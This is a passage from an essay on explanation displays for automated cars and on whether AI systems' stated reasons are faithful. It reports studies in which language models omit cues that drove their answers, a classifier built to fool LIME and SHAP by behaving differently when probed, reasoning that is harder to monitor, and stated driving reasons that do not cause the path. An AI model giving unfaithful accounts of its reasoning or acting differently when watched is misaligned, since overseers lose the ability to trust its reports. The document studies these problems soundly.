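Some newer models accept written instructions, so a driver can try to correct the car. An instruction to go round the bus might produce the right path, but the driver couldn't tell whether the car had registered that the bus was empty or would now drive round any bus. The two-way model's lasting contribution is to treat correction as part of transparency. A display that lets people correct a mistaken belief also lets them test whether that belief affects what the car does.

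### Agents that write their plans down

The assumption that learned systems hold no readable plans is less true now than it was in 2014. Systems built on language models can write a goal, a list of steps and a reason for each before they act. A model like NVIDIA's receives camera images, writes a reason and then generates a path, which depends on everything before it. For the bus, it could write that it is stopping because passengers may step out, and a display could show that sentence unchanged.

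Writing reasons also seems to help this model drive. Compared with a version that produced only paths, it planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. NVIDIA opened a successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, to commercial use in August 2026. TMTPost's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署* lists a path, a chain of reasoning and a driving intention among the model's outputs. These outputs cover much of SAT Levels 1 and 2.

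This is the most effective of the replies, because it produces a written reason that a display can show. That reason may not match the real cause of the action, and a car has little time to write it. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presents the limits of the car's own computer as a central problem for such models.

Several developers are responding with models that reason in fewer words, or none. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 130 methods for reasoning in driving models. Text was still the most common form, but some methods used predicted images of the road, internal numbers that people can't read, or the results of outside tools. One of these methods replaced its written reasoning with six internal positions. It scored slightly higher on a planning test than the version that wrote its reasoning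 out (88.84 against 88.29) and took 4.46 seconds instead of 6.58.

*XCoT-VLA* (2026), from the carmaker XPeng, similarly replaces sentences with two to six compact symbols, and *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025) moves the reasoning entirely into internal numbers. Good driving doesn't seem to require written reasons either. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a small camera-only network that scored higher than NVIDIA's first two reasoning models in a driving simulator.

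Predicted images may be the most promising of these alternatives for a SAT display. If a model generates images of a passenger walking out from behind the bus in the next few seconds, a screen could show that forecast and an engineer could check it against what happened. Tang and colleagues warn that a realistic picture can still get distances or people's behaviour wrong. Compact symbols and internal numbers would need to be translated before they were useful on a display.

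Other models write out their reasoning only some of the time. The model in *STEER* (2026) first chooses whether to reason in words or produce a path directly. A car built this way could stop behind one bus with a written reason and behind the next without one. For the second stop, the display would have to leave the reason blank or get it from another source.

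## Can a learned system's account of its own reasoning be trusted?

A reason shown on a display is useful only if it is the actual reason for the system's choice. If RoboLeader had chosen a detour for other reasons and added "dense fog ahead" afterwards, users would have learned little about the choice by checking for fog.

An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that caused the decision, and plausible if it sounds right to a person. The explanation "Stopping because passengers may step out" is plausible for almost any stop behind a bus, but it is unfaithful if the network stops behind every large vehicle, whether or not it carries passengers.

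### Change the cause and watch the decision

Suppose a car stops and its display gives a bus's open doors as the reason. An engineer can rerun the scene in a simulator with only the doors changed, from open to closed. If the car still stops, the doors probably weren't the reason. The engineer can also change something the explanation leaves out, such as the colour of the bus. If the car now drives on, the explanation omitted a cause.

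When a system writes its reason before it acts, the engineer can also edit the reason, keep the scene the same, and see whether the action changes to match.

These tests can give misleading results. A red light beyond the bus would keep the car waiting after the doors closed, even if the open doors were also a real cause of the wait. The network may also react to how unusual an altered image is rather than to the specific change. Experimenters therefore need controls, such as rewording a reason without changing its meaning.

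### Explanations added afterwards

A post hoc explanation is produced after the decision, either by a separate method or by the system itself in a later output. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the decision, are a common example.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues took trained image classifiers and replaced the numbers they had learned with random ones, layer by layer. A scrambled network can't recognise anything, so a saliency map that depends on what the network learned should change a great deal. Maps from some methods did, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM changed very little and still traced the outline of the object, much as a simple edge detector would. A person would probably find such a map convincing because it picks out the right object, even though the network can no longer recognise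 that object.

LIME has a different weakness, because the slightly altered inputs it tries may not look like real cases. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues exploited this by building a classifier that judged real people by their race but switched to a harmless rule when it detected LIME's altered inputs. LIME then reported the harmless rule. They had to design the classifier to deceive, so the result doesn't show that LIME is usually wrong. But a loan officer who sees "existing debt" at the top of LIME's list can't tell from the list alone whether it reflects how the model treats real applicants.

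### Did the model mention the hint?

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like a more direct source of reasons. Researchers test this reasoning by planting a cue in the question, such as a note suggesting answer B. They keep the cases where the model switches to B, since the cue very likely caused the switch, and count how often the written reasoning mentions the cue.

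The best-known early experiment comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin and colleagues. In one version, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

Those models wrote their reasoning only when a prompt asked for it. Later "reasoning models" are trained to reason at length before they answer. They mention cues more often, but not reliably. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned about 25% of the cues it had used, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

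*Lie to Me* (2026) reports higher rates. The models acknowledged the hint in their thinking in about 87.5% of cases, but in the text of the answer in only about 28.6%. A display that quotes the explanation in the answer would therefore leave out most of the hints acknowledged in the thinking.

These figures come from a keyword search, which is a coarse method. Over the whole experiment, one automated classifier rated 82.6% of the reasoning as faithful, and another, which used a Claude model as judge, rated 69.7% as faithful. The largest gap between them, 43 percentage points, was for hints that steer a model toward agreeing with the user. Some of the improvement since 2025 may therefore come from the choice of models and judges.

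*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which tested three small models on multiple-choice questions, argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced its answer. For instance, a hint might lead a model to consider answer B first, but the steps it then writes might still determine its answer. Such an account is incomplete but not necessarily false.

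That is a fair objection to calling all such reasoning unfaithful, but it is less reassuring to someone using a display, because the missing factor may be the one they would have challenged. A loan officer who reads that a model counted debt and job history against an applicant would want to know if it had also counted the postcode.

A planted hint is also easy to name as a cause, because it is a short piece of text in the question. The causes of a real decision may be harder to put into words. Newer models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

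### Driving models that give a reason and a path

A driving model such as NVIDIA's writes a reason and then produces a path, so its developers can train the two to agree. The reward in *Alpamayo-R1* combines three scores: the quality of the written reason, the agreement between the reason and the path, and the quality of the path. Another AI model grades the reason by checking whether it describes the same driving decision as a reference and identifies the right causes in the scene.

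Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, measure agreement in more detail. Their model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre (such as "yield"), then produces a path. They check whether the description fits the scene, the justification fits the description, the manoeuvre fits the justification, the path fits the manoeuvre, and the path fits the justification. An output counts as consistent only if it passes all five checks.

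They trained a second AI model to make these checks and used its verdicts as a reward. The table shows results on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States.

| Training | Passed all five checks | Path fitted the justification | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded examples | 27.7% | 43.2% | 6.12 m |
| With a reward for accurate paths | 43.4% | 59.1% | 4.17 m |
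| With a reward for accuracy and consistency | 61.4% | 71.1% | 4.32 m |

Rewarding consistency made the outputs much more consistent and slightly less accurate, but almost four in ten still failed at least one check. The improvement may also be overstated, because Google's Gemini both labelled the examples used to train the checking model and judged the final results. Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87–95% of examples, depending on the check, so its verdicts are reasonable, but a driving model could still learn to fit quirks in Gemini's judgments.

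Foutter and colleagues also inserted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. In one, an Alpamayo model wrote that it would yield to the cyclist but steered without slowing down. Their own model's reasoning and path were both appropriate in 7.6% of cases (about five scenes), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about two scenes.

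### Why agreement is not enough

Even perfect agreement would leave open whether the reason had caused the path. The scene can produce the reason, which then produces the path:

scene → reason → path

The scene can also produce each of them separately:

reason ← scene → path

Foutter and colleagues prove that a model whose actions come only through its stated reasoning will pass all their checks, provided the checks are accurate. Passing doesn't prove that a model works this way, because a model that computes the path by another route can also pass every check. Either kind of model could see a bus, write "stop for the bus" and stop.

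In Alpamayo, nothing forces the part that generates the path to use the written reason. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes a design in which that part also has access to the processed camera images and the car's recent motion. Tang and colleagues warn that training can encourage the system to bypass the reason, because learning a path directly from images is simpler than writing a reason and then following it.

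To tell the two arrangements apart, an experimenter has to change the reason and keep the scene fixed. If the reason causes the path, the path should change to match. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues did this with four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). In one edit, they changed "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" to "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side". They also deleted the reason and, for comparison, blanked the cameras.

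The table shows how far the path moved on average. The two columns for edited reasons subtract the effect of a harmless paraphrase, so a figure near zero means the edit moved the path no more than a change of wording did.

| Model | Reason deleted | Decision in the reason changed | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
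| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

(The ORION figures come from a different set of recordings.)

AutoVLA and ORION depended more on the presence of text than on its meaning. Changing ORION's reason to support a different decision altered its path no more than paraphrasing the reason did. Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to meaning, but changing the meaning moved its path only about a fifth as far as removing the camera input did. Removing the reason entirely hardly changed the path. Apparently, a false reason can pull this model off course, but its own reason adds little to what the path generator already gets from the images.

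Manalu and colleagues then checked whether a model that wrote "left" or "right" in its unedited reasons went that way. On the same recordings, AutoVLA did so in 66 of 74 cases, while Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 71 of 155, no better than chance. AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction more often even though changing the decision in its reason affected its path less than Alpamayo-1.5's. This is possibly because AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could produce both the stated direction and the turn.

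The result for Alpamayo-1.5 may look worse than it is. The researchers judged direction by where the path ended, and a car that nudges left on a road bending right can still finish to the right of where it started. AutoVLA's stated directions led to paths several metres apart, so its manoeuvres were probably easier to classify.

They also tested whether the reasons depended on the scene by erasing the objects that three of the models had named. They chose an editing tool that also removes shadows and reflections, and discarded images that still showed a trace of the object, such as the glow of a tail light. The new reasons no longer mentioned the erased objects, which is encouraging, but the path did not always change when the reason did. After one edit, Alpamayo-1.5's reason changed from nudging right to nudging left, while its path stayed about the same.

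*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that the stated reason had no measurable influence on Alpamayo-1.5, whereas Manalu and colleagues found a modest one. Its tests inserted reasons for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration into the same scene, and the model produced nearly identical paths as long as it had either its camera images or its recent motion. The two studies used different edits and controls, which could explain why their results differ. In both, the camera images mattered far more than the reason.

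If someone edits a car's stated reason to say that the road is clear when a pedestrian is in view, the car should still act on what its cameras detect. A car whose driving depends only weakly on the text may therefore be safer, but its display shouldn't present the text as the cause of the manoeuvre.

### Reading the activity inside the network

Researchers can measure a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs, instead of relying on what the model writes. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) showed such measurements to ordinary users during a chat with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

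They tracked six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each, they averaged the activations when the model displayed the trait and subtracted the average when it displayed the opposite. The result is a direction *v* in the network's activity. If *a* is the activity just before the model replies, the score is

*s* = (*a* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖²

which measures how far the current activity points in the direction of the trait. To check the scores, they instructed the model to show each trait at levels from 1 to 10. The scores followed the instructed levels closely, with an R² of at least 0.90 for every trait.

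The experiment's 246 participants first chatted for ten minutes without a display. In a second chat, 81 again had no display, 85 saw a static chart of the traits, and 80 saw a chart that updated after every message, along with a history of each trait. Participants rated the model's traits before and after the chat, and the researchers measured how far the ratings were from the activation scores.

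| Comparison | Difference in rating error, averaged over the chat |
|---|---|
| Either display against none | smaller error with a display (*d* = −0.36) |
| Updating display against fixed display | smaller error with updates (*d* = −0.32) |

Both effects are modest. People without a display, but not those with one, became more confident that they could predict the model, although they were no better at it. A fixed chart can also go out of date. In one participant's chat, the chart showed slight empathy at the start, but the score dropped sharply when the participant began asking about retirement savings.

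The main weakness is that the activation scores were both what the chart displayed and what counted as the right answers. Karny and colleagues rightly reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation and not just copy the last reading, but someone who remembered the chart's usual position would still do well. One participant ignored the updating chart, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the top rating for empathy. The chatbot's average empathy score was −0.38, so the experiment counted this rating as a large error. The replies did read as supportive, and it isn't obvious that the participant was wrong rather than the score.

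The display also shows the model's traits instead of its reasons. A user who sees a high sycophancy score knows to be careful with the model's praise, but still doesn't know why the model recommended a particular investment. The score is closer to information about the agent's current state, which is SAT Level 1, than to information about its reasoning.

Another method comes closer to SAT Level 2. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to turn activations into text and another to turn the text back into activations. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations match the originals, so the text has to carry information about the original activations.

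In one case, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. A translation of the model's internal activity suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator and relied on its own result. A separate method, which traces how parts of the network affect the output, supported this account. The explanation would be useful to an operator who wanted to know why the model had ignored its calculator.

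Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also applied the editing test. When the model was partway through a rhyme, the translation indicated that the model planned to end on "rabbit". They changed the text to refer to a mouse, converted it back into activations and used the difference to alter the network's activity. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This is evidence that the translation had identified something that affects the output, though not that its account was complete.

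The translations also contain many false statements, such as an invented quotation or a reference to a historical king who isn't in the passage. Researchers can catch these errors by checking the passage, but they have no such record for checking claims about what the model believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than details, look for claims that recur, and confirm important findings by other means. These checks are practical for an investigator with an afternoon to spend, but not for a driver with a 7-second time budget.

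According to Lindsey, turning internal activity into text is proving workable, and Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, but they are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. A monitor that sometimes raises a false alarm can still be useful because a person can review the case, but a false reason displayed to a driver gets no such review.

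### What a display could honestly say

An honest display at SAT Level 2 would word each reason according to the evidence for it. For the car waiting behind the bus, it might use these messages:

| What the engineers know | What the display could say |
|---|---|
| A programmed rule rejected the path round the bus | "Not passing: solid line" |
| Tests show how the car usually behaves | "This car usually waits when a bus hides the road" |
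| The car stops with the bus in the scene and drives on without it | "Stopped because of the bus" |
| The model wrote a reason that nobody has tested | "Model's note, not verified: passengers may step out" |
| None of these | "Bus ahead, doors open. No verified reason for stopping" |

The message "Stopped because of the bus" is a smaller claim than the model's note, but it has passed a test. Engineers would usually have to run that test after the drive, so the message is more useful to an investigator or a passenger making a complaint than to a driver in traffic.

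Labelling a reason as unverified may not be enough. Karny and colleagues cite earlier research in which even unfaithful explanations raised people's trust, and a rider could easily remember the reason and forget the label. A written reason that hasn't passed an editing test in similar scenes probably belongs in a log for engineers rather than on the screen.

Showing "No verified reason" at every stop would also become tiresome, and a driver may not have time to read it. A manufacturer could explain the limit once, in training or in the manual, and leave the space for reasons empty on the road. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026), an interview study with 13 people who build multi-agent AI systems, one participant said that products come with lists of what they can do but rarely of what they can't. A list of an automated car's limits should include the lack of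 a verified reason.

Leaving the space for a reason blank also has a drawback, since RoboLeader's users caught fewer mistakes when they weren't given reasons. A loan officer has time to check, so "No verified reason for this score" could usefully prompt them to look at the figures behind the score. A driver would do better with just the car's detections and forecasts.
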